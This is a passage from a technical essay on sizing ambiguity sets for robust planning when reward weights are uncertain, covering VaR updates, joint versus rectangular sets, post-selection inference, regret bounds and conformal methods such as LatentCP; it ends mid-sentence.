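The update is equivalent to planning for the worst case over a half-space of transition probabilities, those whose expected next value is at least its VaR. This half-space contains the true probabilities at the required level, so it is technically a credible region, but one that changes with the value function. With plenty of data, the intersection of these half-spaces over all value functions is an ellipsoid of constant radius, 1.645 at the 5% level. Lobo and colleagues adapt Gupta's theorem to show that any fixed credible region must extend beyond this ellipsoid in some direction by a factor of at least

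√(χ² quantile with S − 1 degrees of freedom) / (normal quantile).

At the 5% level, this factor is 1.9 for 5 states, 4.0 for 30 and 5.0 for 50. (The paper's prose states the ratio the wrong way round, but the theorem is correct.)

In the earlier example of three outcomes worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1, Lobo and colleagues report 0.025 for a credible set and 0.17 for the VaR. Behzadian and colleagues use the same example and report −0.06 for an evenly weighted set and 0.16 for a reshaped one. The probability of the −1 outcome has a Beta(1, 20) posterior, whose 80% quantile is 0.077, so the exact VaR is 0.25 − 1.25 × 0.077 = 0.153. No valid guarantee at this level can be higher, so 0.16 and 0.17 probably reflect sampling error.

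Lobo and colleagues also compared the methods on larger tasks. The table shows the 5th percentile of each policy's return over test models from the posterior, so higher is better. The two pest-control columns use different numbers of posterior samples.

| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Pest control (small) | Pest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at every step | 68.5 | 458.0 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
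| Reshaped credible sets | 67.9 | 454.1 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
| Ordinary credible sets | 67.3 | 369.7 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Hoeffding sets | 51.5 | 0.0 | −8,648 | −9,127 |
| Soft-robust | 61.8 | 460.6 | −3,647 | −6,933 |

The first three methods are too close to separate in RiverSwim, where the VaR method's margin of error is about 5. In pest control, the VaR method clearly outperforms credible sets. A soft-robust method did best in the inventory task. Lobo and colleagues describe it as maximising the mean return, and it gives no probabilistic guarantee. When they allowed a 30% failure probability, it also did better than the VaR method in RiverSwim and the larger pest-control task. These results measure how well the policies performed rather than the returns guaranteed in advance, and a method without a guarantee can still produce a good policy.

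If an agent applied the VaR update to uncertain rewards, it would subtract a separate penalty at every step. This does no harm in the delivery example because all the uncertainty comes from one weight. The penalty for four hours on unfamiliar ground is 4 × 1.645 whether the robot adds up the hours first or penalises each one. When different steps depend on different weights, the agent overestimates its risk because it ignores the chance that good and bad surprises will offset each other. Lobo and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that it ignores such correlations.

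### Separate intervals and joint sets

Most robust MDP methods use rectangular sets, which let an imaginary opponent choose the worst value for each state and action separately. The agent can then plan one state at a time. A joint set restricts the combinations of values that the opponent may choose. Planning with joint sets of transition probabilities is NP-hard in general.

Rectangular sets can make guarantees conservative when rewards are uncertain. Suppose a policy's return is the average of 100 unknown rewards, one per state–action pair. Each reward has a normal posterior with standard deviation 1, and the designer allows a 5% failure probability. The simplest safe method sets a lower limit for each reward and applies a union bound, which adds up the limits' failure probabilities. Each limit may then fail with probability 0.05%, which puts it 3.29 standard deviations below the mean.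 The rectangular set allows all 100 rewards to be at their limits at once, so the guaranteed return is 3.29 below the mean return.

If the rewards are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.1. A joint set of radius 1.645 then lowers the guarantee by 0.16, a twentieth as much as separate intervals with a union bound. The union bound accounts for a factor of 2 in this difference, and letting all the rewards be bad at once accounts for a factor of 10.

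| Set | Cost if the rewards are independent | Cost if one weight determines all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Separate limits with a union bound | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Separate limits at 5% each | 1.645 | 1.645 |
| Joint 95% credible ellipsoid | 1.12 | 1.96 |
| Joint set of radius 1.645 | 0.16 | 1.645 |

With independent rewards, even the joint credible ellipsoid gives a penalty about a third as large as separate limits with a union bound, although it covers all 100 rewards. When one weight determines every reward, the errors don't average out, and only the union bound makes the penalty larger than necessary.

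The second row of the table shows another difference between rewards and transitions. For transitions, the standard proof needs the bound to hold at every state at once, because an error at one state affects the values of all the states that lead to it. For rewards with a normal posterior, the agent can skip the union bound, because the standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations. This can fail for other posteriors. In the example of two terrains with a 4% chance of harm each, setting a separate 5% limit for each terrain would rule out harm on both, and the guarantee for the mixed route would be too high.

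The main argument for rectangular sets is that they make planning tractable, but this argument mostly doesn't apply to rewards. If the agent knows the transition probabilities, planning against any closed, bounded convex set of reward weights is a convex problem, because the return is linear in the visit counts and in the weights. For an ellipsoid, this problem is the cone program above. A designer might still have other reasons to let the opponent choose weights separately at each step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did so to make better use of a small number of samples.

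### When states share unknown parameters

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, reduce the cost of separate intervals when a few unknown quantities determine many transition probabilities. In one of their examples, a Mars rover communicates over two unreliable satellite channels with unknown reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂. The chance of successful communication at a given position is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where v₁ and v₂ are known. They construct a confidence region as follows:

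1. Pool the observations from all transitions that have the same formula.
2. Compute a confidence interval from l to u for each formula, dividing ε among the formulas.
3. Turn each interval into a constraint l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u.
4. Keep only the values of θ₁ and θ₂ that satisfy all the constraints.

Observations at one position can thus narrow the possible success rates at another, including positions the rover has never visited. Exact planning with the resulting set is NP-hard in general, so Schnitzer and colleagues enlarge it in several ways. The tightest option lets the opponent choose new parameters from the region for every state and action. Another option needs less computation. It calculates the lowest and highest value of each formula over the region, which again gives separate intervals, but narrower ones.

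They tested these options on 100,000 simulated runs, calculating 99.9% confidence bounds on the performance of the true model's optimal policy. In one version of the rover task, pooling and ordinary intervals bounded the policy's probability of success only between 0 and 0.797. The narrower intervals put it between 0.488 and 0.515 from the same data, with a similar amount of computation. The tightest option did not finish within two hours. In an aircraft task where all the options finished, the tightest option narrowed the range from 0.719–0.767 to 0.725–0.761, but took 47 seconds instead of 6.

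Linear rewards have the structure this method needs, because one set of weights determines the reward in every state. Suppose the evidence limits the weights of mud and sand to between −2 and 2 each, and the designer's opinion of a place with both mud and sand limits the sum of the weights to between −1 and 1. A route with an hour on mud and an hour on sand has a worst case of −4 if the agent uses only the limits on each weight, but −1 if it also uses the limit on their sum.

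Letting the opponent choose new weights for each state would bring back the −4. Fortunately, an agent with uncertain rewards doesn't need this relaxation. If it writes the region as all θ with Mθ ≥ b for some matrix M, linear programming duality gives the worst-case value as

min of u·θ over the region = max of b·λ over all λ ≥ 0 with Mᵀλ = u.

The agent can maximise over λ and the visit counts x together, which makes the whole task one linear program.

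The region can also be empty. Schnitzer and colleagues show that if the model is correct, this happens with probability at most ε, so an empty region is evidence against the model. In the reward example, the designer might rate mud and sand at 1 or more each but the mixed place below 1. No weights fit these ratings, though separate intervals would not have revealed the conflict. The conflict suggests that she cares about something the features leave out.

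### Bandits with an uncertain reward

Petrik and colleagues study offline linear bandits, where the reward weights are the only unknown. Using only a fixed dataset of past choices and rewards, an agent chooses once among k actions with known features, so there are no transitions to learn. If the designer wants a guaranteed return, the earlier cone program applies, with one probability per action in place of the visit counts. The multiplier is still 1.645, regardless of the number of actions or the number of features d.

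Both numbers matter if the designer wants to limit regret. The agent doesn't know which action is best under the true reward, so it has to consider every alternative. For a normal posterior and a policy π, let mₐ and sₐ be the mean and standard deviation of the amount by which action a beats π. Petrik and colleagues prove two upper bounds on the (1 − ε) quantile of regret, both of the form

max over actions a of (mₐ + c·sₐ).

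The first bound comes from a union bound over actions. Regret exceeds a given level only if some action beats π by more than that level. If each of the k actions gets an equal share of ε, the multiplier c is the normal quantile at 1 − ε/k. The second bound uses the credible ellipsoid, so c is the ellipsoid's radius.

| Number of actions k, or of weights d | Multiplier from k actions | Multiplier from d weights |
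|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.58 | 4.28 |
| 100 | 3.29 | 11.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.89 | 32.8 |

The agent can use whichever multiplier is smaller. With 100 weights and 1,000 actions, it would use 3.89 instead of 11.15. As a rule of thumb, Petrik and colleagues say the ellipsoid is tighter only when d is less than the natural logarithm of k. They also prove a lower bound for a class of problems with independent actions, which shows that the first bound is within a constant factor of the best possible.

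Even in a full MDP with known transitions, the union bound's multiplier stays small because it grows slowly with the number of actions. For any given reward, some deterministic policy is optimal, and a task with 20 states and two actions has about a million deterministic policies. Treating each policy as an action gives a multiplier of only 5.3, although a problem with a million constraints would be hard to solve.

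The BRMOB algorithm finds the policy with the lowest bound by solving a cone program. It can then divide ε unevenly, allowing more failure probability for the actions that determine the bound, and solve the program again. In simulations with ε = 10%, BRMOB had lower regret than choosing the action with the highest mean, penalising uncertainty with a credible ellipsoid, or picking a single action using 4,000 posterior samples. The advantage was smallest when there were many more actions than weights.

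BRMOB's policies may randomise, and Petrik and colleagues found that this often lowers regret considerably. In the delivery example, the 95% regret quantile was 1.94 for A and 7.94 for B. If the robot chooses A with probability 0.86 and B otherwise, the quantile falls to 1.69, because B reduces the loss when the ground is bad and the robot seldom misses out when the ground is good. The same mixture lowers the guaranteed return from B's 5.36 to 3.69, so a designer has to decide whether she wants low regret or a high guaranteed return before she chooses a method.

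## When is the smaller set not enough?

With a normal posterior, an ellipsoid of radius 1.645 guarantees any one policy's return with 95% posterior probability, however many reward weights are uncertain. A set this small can fail almost every time if the designer wants a frequentist guarantee for a policy that the agent chose using the same data, a limit on regret, or many guarantees that all hold at once.

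### Choosing a policy and judging it with the same data

Suppose a reward has ten weights whose true values are all zero, so every policy's true return is zero. The agent estimates each weight with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. It can choose any policy whose feature-count vector u has length at most 1. The counts can be negative because the agent measures them against a baseline.

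With an ellipsoid of radius r around the estimate θ̂, the agent solves

max over u of (u·θ̂ − r‖u‖),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. If θ̂ is longer than r, the best u has length 1 and points in the same direction as θ̂, and its worst-case value is ‖θ̂‖ − r. Otherwise the agent does nothing and reports a value of zero. Since the true return is zero, the reported bound is false exactly when θ̂ is longer than r.

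The squared length of θ̂ has a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom, so θ̂ is longer than 1.645 in 98.8% of datasets and longer than 4.28 in 5%. With the small set, the agent's lower bound on return averages 1.44 and is nearly always too high. If the designer had picked one policy before seeing the data, the bound for that policy would have failed in only 5% of datasets.

The failure rate depends on how many options the agent has. Suppose it instead chooses among ten routes with equal deliveries. Each route includes an hour on a different type of ground, and the weights for all ten types are again zero.

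| What the agent can choose | False bounds at radius 1.645 |
|---|---|
| One route, fixed in advance | 5% |
| Any one of the ten routes | 40% |
| Any random mixture of the ten routes | 70% |
| Any u of length at most 1 | 98.8% |

Each route's estimate has a 5% chance of being more than 1.645 too high, so the chance that at least one of the ten is that far off is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Mixing routes makes false guarantees more common because the agent can combine several whose estimates are too high and incur a smaller penalty for uncertainty.

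Smith and Winkler (2006) describe the general problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. People who choose the option with the highest estimated value tend to be disappointed. Penalising uncertainty reduces the disappointment, but a penalty of 1.645 standard errors (the standard deviations of the estimates' errors) is too small when there are many options.

*Valid post-selection inference* (2013) shows that a bound remains valid under any method of selection if all the bounds hold at once. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) proves that this condition is also necessary, by constructing a selection rule that picks a case where the bound fails. *Inference post region selection* (2025) acknowledges that the requirement may seem overly conservative, but notes that it cannot be weakened without assumptions about the selection rule.

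When all the true weights are zero, the worst-case planner chooses the policy with the highest reported bound, which lies in the direction where the estimate is most wrong. A method that Scheffé published in 1959 gives bounds that hold for every linear combination of the weights at once. With normal errors of known size, its multiplier for ten weights is 4.28, the radius of the 95% confidence ellipsoid.

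*On Various Confidence Intervals Post-Model-Selection* (2014) points out that a smaller multiplier may be enough for a particular selection rule. If the agent must pick one of the ten routes without mixing, a multiplier of 2.57 is enough.

The designer can also split the data, so that the agent chooses a policy using one half and calculates that policy's bound from the other. The errors in the second half did not influence the choice, so a penalty of 1.645 standard errors gives a valid frequentist bound. Standard errors from half the data are √2 times as large, so the penalty equals 2.33 full-data standard errors, compared with 4.28 for the confidence ellipsoid. However, the agent has less data for choosing a good policy, and if the bound is disappointing, it cannot try other policies on the second half without bringing back the selection problem.

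### Why the Bayesian guarantee survives selection

Fixing the data also fixes the policy that the agent computes from them. The posterior guarantee holds for every policy given those data, so it holds for the chosen one. Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, trace this argument to Philip Dawid, who wrote in 1994 that a posterior already conditions on all the data and needs no further adjustment for selection.

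Gupta proves that the guarantee survives if the chosen policy and the true reward are independent given the data. They are independent when the agent chooses using only the data behind the posterior and possibly some coin tosses. The guarantee can fail if the choice depends on other information. Suppose two policies are tied, and one gains when the unfamiliar ground is better than expected while the other gains when it is worse. If someone who knows the true weight always picks the policy that will do worse than expected, its bound fails with probability 10% instead of 5%. A more realistic case in Gupta's paper is an analyst who uses held-out data to choose between tied solutions. The analyst can avoid the problem by adding those data to the posterior first.

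The posterior must also include the evidence about the options that were not selected. Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, analyse an example with ten treatments whose true effects are correlated. Suppose the highest result is 3.25. An analyst who looks at this result alone estimates the treatment's effect as 0.65, but the estimate drops to 0.40 after allowing for its being the highest of ten. If the analyst conditions on all ten results, knowing which one was highest does not change the estimate further.

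### Why a flat prior makes the guarantee misleading

In the example with ten zero weights, suppose an agent has a flat prior, which treats all weight vectors as equally plausible. Its posterior is then normal, centred on θ̂, with standard deviation 1 in every direction. Under this posterior, each bound from the small set has a 95% probability of being true. Yet when the true reward is zero, 98.8% of the bounds are false.

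Both figures are correct because they refer to different groups of designers. In ten dimensions, there are far more long vectors than short ones, so a flat prior puts far more weight on long reward vectors. If every true weight is zero, the squared length of θ̂ averages 10. When it equals 10, the posterior mean of the true reward's squared length is 20, so the agent infers that the true reward is larger than the estimate, even if the estimate is pure noise.

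Rasines and Young discuss a simpler version that also comes from Dawid. An analyst measures a quantity θ with noise and reports on it only if the measurement is positive. A very wide prior leaves the measurement almost uncorrected for selection. This is reasonable only if θ is likely to be large, because selection then hardly matters. After selection, a wide prior therefore amounts to a strong claim that no correction is needed, even though it is commonly used to express ignorance.

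A realistic prior helps on average. Suppose designers' weights are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent uses this distribution as its prior. The posterior mean is then θ̂/2, and the bounds fail at most 5% of the time, averaged over all these designers. Smith and Winkler propose this remedy for the optimizer's curse. But for a designer whose weights are all zero, 86% of the bounds are still false, although the average promise falls from 1.44 to 0.40. Such designers are very rare under this prior, which gives a reward vector shorter than 1 a probability of about one in 6,000. A prior with the typical size of the weights estimated from the data would shrink the estimates much further in this case.

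Even with one uncertain quantity, reporting only selected intervals can reduce coverage for particular true values. Rasines and Young use a standard normal prior and a measurement with error variance 0.2, and report an interval only when the measurement is positive. If the true value is −0.5, the 90% credible interval has 92% coverage over all measurements but only 57% over the reported ones. They recommend dividing the likelihood at each possible true value by the probability of selection at that value, which gives more weight to values that rarely lead to a reported interval.

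According to *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), whether a Bayesian needs this correction depends on what is selected. Suppose a company deploys a robot only if its guaranteed return is above a threshold. If the company collects evidence once from each of many designers, and its prior matches these designers, the deployed robots' guarantees need no correction. If it instead repeats the study with one designer until the guaranteed return is high enough, and discards the earlier results, the guarantee needs correcting. A posterior based on all the results would be valid.

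### Regret surrounds the set

A designer who wants to limit regret, the shortfall from the best policy for the true reward, needs a larger set even if she accepts posterior probabilities. Regret is convex in θ because it is the highest of many linear functions, one for each alternative u′:

regret of u = (max over u′ of u′·θ) − u·θ.

Suppose the ten weights now have independent posteriors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the available policies are again those with feature counts of length at most 1. For any θ, the best policy has feature counts in the direction of θ and earns ‖θ‖, so an agent that does nothing has regret ‖θ‖. This regret averages 3.08 and has a 95% quantile of 4.28. The worst regret over the small ellipsoid is 1.645, which is less than the average, and the true regret exceeds it with probability 98.8%.

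A regret guarantee can fail in more ways than a return guarantee. If a policy's return is below its worst-case value, the true reward lies on one side of a single plane, and that side holds 5% of the posterior probability. Regret can be high because any one of the alternative policies does well, and each alternative has its own plane. Together these planes cut off everything outside the ellipsoid, and in ten dimensions that region holds almost all of the posterior probability.

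Regret against one fixed baseline policy u₀ does not have this problem, because it equals (u₀ − u)·θ, which is linear in θ. If the agent does nothing and the baseline has length 1, the 95% quantile of this regret is 1.645, whether there are ten weights or a thousand. A designer can therefore keep the small set to find out how much the robot might lose compared with its current software, but she needs a larger one to compare it with the best possible robot.

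The large ellipsoid gives the exact regret quantile for doing nothing, but it can be too cautious for other policies. If the agent chooses a policy of length 1, the worst regret over the ellipsoid of radius 4.28 is 8.56, because the worst θ points opposite to the policy, while the actual 95% quantile is about 5.3. A designer who cares about regret may do better to calculate its quantile directly or, if there are only a few alternatives, to use the smaller multipliers that Petrik and colleagues derive from the number of actions.

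### One convex constraint is enough

Gupta proves that a single convex constraint can force the set to be almost as large as a credible region. The constraint limits the distance between θ and a fixed point c:

‖θ − c‖² − x² ≤ 0,

where x is the limit and we measure distance in posterior standard deviations. Suppose c is the posterior mean and the set Θ extends 1.645 from it in every direction. The limit x = 1.645 then holds for every reward in Θ, so the agent would call it safe. With ten weights, the true reward satisfies it with a probability of only 1.2%. To meet a 95% guarantee, Θ must extend at least 4.28 from c in some direction.

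The regret of doing nothing is an example of this constraint, where c = 0 and x is the promised limit on regret. The proof for returns fails here because the harmful region is everything outside a ball, and no single plane can separate that region from the set.

Gupta's own version places c at the true parameter and assumes that the posterior mean approaches it faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. Ordinary estimates don't converge that fast, so the version centred on the posterior mean applies more widely. Gupta advises analysts to look for concave formulations of their problem where possible. For rewards, this could mean comparing the agent with a fixed baseline instead of the best policy for each reward.

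### Many promises from one set

The small set's guarantee applies to each policy separately. If a robot will work in a hundred buildings, and its guaranteed return in each depends on a different, independent weight, about five of the guarantees will fail on average. The probability that all of them hold is 0.6%.

The larger set that she needs depends on what she wants to promise:

- For the total return over all the buildings, the small set is enough. The total is a linear function of θ, and its feature counts are the sum of those for the separate buildings.
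- For a known list of k promises, she can divide the 5% failure probability among them, as in the union bound for regret. For a hundred promises, the radius is then 3.29, however many weights there are.
- For any policy that anyone might choose later, possibly knowing more about the true reward, she needs a credible region.

With ten weights, dividing the failure probability among the promises gives a smaller radius than the credible ellipsoid for up to about 5,300 promises, so a long list of tasks alone doesn't justify using a credible region. A stronger reason to use one is that the designer doesn't know the tasks yet, or that other people will pick them. Petrik and Russell object that credible regions protect all policies at once when the agent runs only one, but the designer needs that protection if she publishes the set for others to use.

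The same distinction applies when a developer scores a language model's answers with one uncertain reward function. The average score over a fixed collection of questions is linear in the reward weights, so the small set gives a valid posterior bound on it. The developer needs a larger set to guarantee that the bounds on all the individual answers hold at once.

When a company serves many users, each user may have different reward weights and a separate ambiguity set. If a thousand users each receive a 95% return guarantee, about 50 of the guarantees will fail. This is acceptable if the company only promises that each guarantee has a 95% chance of holding. If it wants a 95% chance that every guarantee holds, each one can have at most a 0.005% chance of failing. If the posteriors are normal, a radius of 3.89 for each user is enough, even if every user has a hundred uncertain weights.

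### When small sets pass the frequentist test

For one policy chosen from the data, a small Bayesian set can still have good frequentist properties when there is enough evidence. Gupta proves that the probability of a false promise over repeated datasets eventually falls to ε or less, under these main conditions:

- The set meets the posterior guarantee, and it shrinks towards the true parameter as the data grow.
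- The posterior and the maximum-likelihood estimate behave as the Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes, and the distance between the posterior mean and the estimate becomes negligible compared with their uncertainty.
- The constraints are linear in the unknown parameter, as a policy's return is.
- With the true parameter known, the problem has exactly one best solution.

The proof for a policy's return goes as follows:

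1. With enough data, any convex set that meets the posterior guarantee contains an ellipsoid with a radius only slightly below 1.645.
2. A promise can therefore be false only if the estimate is too high by about 1.645 standard errors or more in the direction of the chosen policy û.
3. As the data accumulate, û approaches the one best policy, so its direction depends less and less on the errors in the estimate.
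4. In a fixed direction, the estimate is too high by 1.645 standard errors with probability 5%.

The example with ten zero weights fails the last condition. Every policy is optimal when the true reward is zero, so û does not converge to any one of them. It continues to depend on the errors in the estimate, however small they become.

Suppose the agent collects n noisy ratings of each weight, so that the standard error is 1/√n. The table compares a true reward of zero with a true reward of length 1, which therefore has a unique best policy.

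| Ratings per weight | False promises, reward of length 1 | False promises, reward of zero | Average promise, reward of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% | 98.8% | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 6% | 98.8% | 0.014 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.1% | 98.8% | 0.0014 |

Even with a unique best policy, the failure rate is still four times its target after a hundred ratings per weight. The theorem gives no sufficient sample size, and no sample size is enough for every possible reward, because at any n a reward much shorter than 1/√n behaves almost like zero. A designer who needs 95% frequentist coverage of the promise for all true rewards at a given sample size therefore cannot use this theorem to justify the smaller set.

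The proof also divides by the size of the best policy's feature counts, so it doesn't directly apply when the best policy is to do nothing, which has feature counts of zero. And the theorem doesn't help with weights that the data provide no information about, such as the weight on lava.

Gupta's portfolio test gives a rough idea of how much weight a misleading prior can carry before it causes problems. With 300 observations, the investor's portfolios broke the risk limit in more than the allowed 10% of datasets only when the prior carried about 58% as much weight as the data. The average return fell below that of the corresponding confidence-region set when the prior and the data carried about equal weight.

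The size of a false promise matters as well as its frequency. With a true reward of zero and 10,000 ratings per weight, nearly every promise is false, but the agent overstates its return by only 0.014 on average. A designer might accept this if a typical policy has a return of several units. She should be more concerned if she has little data or plans to use the promised return as evidence that using the robot is better than doing nothing.

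## Can conformal prediction set the size without trusting the posterior?

A 95% credible region is only as reliable as the posterior it is computed from. In the example where each designer gives one noisy rating y of the unfamiliar ground, the robot's interval y/2 ± 1.39 is based on a prior that gives designers' weights a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation is actually 2, this interval contains the right weight for only 78% of designers.

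Conformal prediction can set the size without a correct posterior by testing predictions on earlier cases with known answers. This is difficult for rewards because nobody can look up a designer's true reward function.

### Split conformal prediction

Suppose for now that the company selling the robot has somehow learned the true weights of n past designers, who form the calibration sample. The method has four steps:

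1. Choose a score that measures how badly a case fits the robot's prediction, such as |θ − y/2|. The choice must not depend on the calibration sample.
2. Compute the score of each past designer.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the threshold q. If k is larger than n, the threshold is infinite.
4. For a new designer, keep every weight whose score is at most q, which gives the interval y/2 ± q.

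The guarantee requires the n past designers and the new one to be exchangeable. If they are, the earlier counting argument for a finite list of posterior samples applies, with real designers in place of the samples. The new designer's score is then at most q with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − ε.

At ε = 5%, the company needs at least 19 past designers for a finite interval. With many more, q settles at 2.19 and coverage is 95%, even though the prior is wrong. A poor prediction rule makes the interval wider but doesn't lower its coverage below the target.

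This 95% is marginal coverage, an average over all designers. Conditional coverage would require 95% for each kind of designer. In the example, coverage is nearly 100% for designers with a weight of 0, 92% for a weight of −3 and 65% for a weight of −4. Conformal calibration has corrected the typical size of the interval, but as with a credible interval, coverage is still below 95% for designers with unusual wishes.

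### Conformal sets for robust planning

The same steps can set the radius of an ellipsoid. The score is the distance between the true weights and the robot's estimate μ, measured in posterior standard deviations, and the threshold is the radius r. *Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (Johnstone and Cox, 2021) builds ellipsoids from this distance. *Conformal Contextual Robust Optimization* (Patel, Rayan and Tewari, 2023) and *End-to-End Conformal Calibration for Optimization under Uncertainty* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2024) also use conformal calibration to size sets for worst-case planning.

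Calibrating the distance still leaves excess caution when the reward has many features. If the posterior is normal and correct, and the reward has a hundred uncertain weights, the calibrated radius approaches 11.15, the same as for a credible ellipsoid. To get closer to 1.645, the company would have to score returns instead of distances. For each past designer, the robot chooses a policy by a fixed rule, and the score is how many posterior standard deviations that policy's true return falls below its posterior mean. The 95% quantile of these scores is the multiplier for the return guarantee.

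With a correct normal posterior and a policy fixed in advance, this multiplier approaches 1.645 for any number of weights. In the example with the wrong prior, it is 2.60 for policy B. The company must fix the planning rule before calibrating it. If it puts 2.60 into the planner as a new penalty, the robot may choose different policies, whose shortfalls nobody has measured.

Robust optimization often concerns quantities that can be observed later, such as prices or demand, but an analyst trying to learn what a person wants may see only her decisions. *Conformal Inverse Optimization* (Lin, Delage and Chan, 2024) learns a set of parameters from these decisions and then plans for the worst case in that set. Calibrating on decisions can ensure that the set usually contains some weights that would make the next observed decision optimal, but these need not be the true weights. For example, a designer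 who picks policy A over policy B reveals only that her weight for the unfamiliar ground is above −1. A set containing only the weight 0 is consistent with her decision and gives A a return of 10, but if her true weight is −0.9, the return is 6.4.

### From visible choices to hidden rewards

Treating a reward estimated from a single choice as the truth in the calibration step fails badly for comparisons. If a person prefers one response to another, the reward difference that best fits that choice is infinite. Another option is to simulate people with known rewards, but this requires a prior over rewards, which conformal prediction was supposed to make unnecessary.

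Zheng, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, propose a method called LatentCP that avoids both. It calibrates a prediction set for something observable and then asks which hidden parameters are compatible with that set. Each case has a context x, a hidden parameter θ and an observed response. The method needs a forward model, which gives the probability of each response for any θ, but it doesn't need to know how θ varies across cases. The paper writes α for the miscoverage level of the hidden parameter, the role that ε has played so far, and γ, here unrelated to discounting, for the miscoverage level of the response. The analyst chooses γ below α and proceeds as follows:

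1. Use split conformal prediction to build a set C of responses that contains the next response with probability at least 1 − γ.
2. For each candidate θ, use the forward model to calculate the probability that the response falls in C.
3. Keep θ if this probability is at least 1 − γ/α.

The proof relies on Markov's inequality. Let R be the probability, under the new case's true parameter, that the response falls outside C. R varies from case to case, and its average is the overall probability that the response misses C, so E[R] ≤ γ. Step 3 drops the true parameter only if R > γ/α. Since R is never negative, Markov's inequality gives

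P(R > γ/α) ≤ E[R] / (γ/α) ≤ α.

For example, with α = 10% and γ = 2%, responses fall outside C at most 2% of the time on average, so the chance of falling outside exceeds 20% in at most 10% of cases.

To apply this to the robot, suppose each past designer rated the unfamiliar ground twice, while the new designer has given only one rating. The first rating y is the context and the second is the response. The forward model says that a rating equals the weight plus standard normal noise. The robot predicts the second rating as y/2, and LatentCP turns the errors of these predictions into an interval around y/2 for the weight. With α = 5% and a large calibration sample, its radius depends on γ:

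| γ | Radius for the second rating | Radius for the weight | Fewest past designers for a finite set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 3.36 | 3.36 | 39 |
| 1% | 3.86 | 3.02 | 99 |
| 0.5% | 4.21 | 2.93 | 199 |
| 0.1% | 4.94 | 2.88 | 999 |
| 0.01% | 5.84 | 2.96 | 9,999 |

Lowering γ widens the set of ratings but also makes the test in step 3 stricter, so the best γ is an intermediate value. At that value, the interval has a radius of 2.88, compared with 2.19 if the company knew the true weights. It covers 99% of designers instead of 95%, because Markov's inequality allows for much worse distributions of R than the one in this example.

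An analyst who trusted the weights to be normally distributed could do better by estimating their spread from the ratings, an approach called empirical Bayes. Her interval would have a radius of 1.75 and 95% average coverage. Zheng and colleagues compared LatentCP with empirical Bayes and other methods on eight simulated problems, with a 90% coverage target and results averaged over 50 runs. In one problem, the response was the square of the hidden parameter plus noise, so the data did not determine the parameter's sign. LatentCP reached the target in all eight problems, while the alternatives often fell short when their assumptions failed. LatentCP's sets were larger than those built from the true parameters, especially when different parameters produced similar responses.

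They also tested the method on 1,689 California wildfires, where the hidden parameter is the underlying rate of fires. Choosing γ on separate data made the sets 11.1% smaller on average than setting γ to α/2. Nobody knows the true rates, so this test can measure the sets' size but not their coverage.

An analyst who computes sets for several values of γ can combine them by taking a weighted average of the ratios R/γ and keeping the parameters for which it is at most 1/α. This preserves the guarantee because each ratio averages at most 1, so their weighted average does too. Keeping only the parameters that every set contains would not preserve it, because the sets' errors add up. In the paper's simulations, averaging the ratios made the sets smaller in a problem with categorical responses, but not in Gaussian, Poisson or yes-or-no problems.

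### What one comparison says about the reward

In *LatentCP-DPO*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply LatentCP to human preferences between language model responses. They first train a pilot model on some of the labelled comparisons. They then score each comparison by the negative logarithm of the probability that the pilot model gave to the person's actual choice, and use a separate labelled sample to set the score threshold. For a new pair of responses, the prediction set can contain either label, both labels or neither. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the probability of each choice for any reward difference.

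Take α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02. If the prediction set contains only "response 1 wins", LatentCP keeps the reward differences that give this outcome a probability of at least 1 − 0.02/0.1 = 0.8. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that means

1/(1 + exp(−m)) ≥ 0.8, or m ≥ ln 4 ≈ 1.39,

where m is the reward of response 1 minus that of response 0. There is no upper limit on m, because a larger difference only makes the predicted choice more likely. If the set contains both labels, every reward difference gives it a probability of 1, so the method excludes nothing. An empty set would exclude everything, so Liu and colleagues keep all differences in that case too.

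One-label sets require very predictable choices. Suppose people choose the better response 80% of the time in every pair, and the pilot model predicts this rate correctly. The less popular choice then accounts for 20% of the calibration sample, far more than the 2% that the prediction set may miss, so every set contains both labels. The method then gives no information about the size of the reward difference, although a Bradley–Terry model could estimate it quite accurately from the data. If instead a fifth of the pairs have a 99% favourite and the rest a 70% favourite, the clear pairs get one-label sets. Their true reward difference is 4.6, but the method shows only that it is at least 1.39.

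The coverage is an average over pairs of responses. Even if a single designer with a fixed reward function labels all the data, the guarantee is only that the set contains her true reward difference for at least 90% of new pairs. The set could miss it for every pair that involves lava, if those pairs make up no more than 10% of the total.

This also makes it hard to combine the sets into one ambiguity set for the reward weights. Each one-label set restricts θ to a half-space, but if 20 of these constraints each have a 10% chance of being wrong, two of them will be wrong on average. For a 90% chance that all 20 are right, the union bound requires α = 0.5% for each pair. γ must be even smaller, so the calibration sample would need at least 200 comparisons for the prediction sets to exclude anything.

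### When the choice model is slightly wrong

The coverage bound assumes that people choose according to the forward model. Liu and colleagues measure the error of this assumption by Δ, the average total variation distance between people's true choice probabilities and those of the model. For a pair, this distance is the difference between the true and modelled probabilities that response 1 wins. The average of R can then be as high as γ + Δ, and Markov's inequality gives

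P(the set misses the true reward difference) ≤ (γ + Δ)/(γ/α) = α(1 + Δ/γ).

With γ = 0.02, an average error of 0.02 doubles the permitted miscoverage from 10% to 20%. A larger γ makes the bound less sensitive to model error, but then the set says less about the reward. For α = 0.1:

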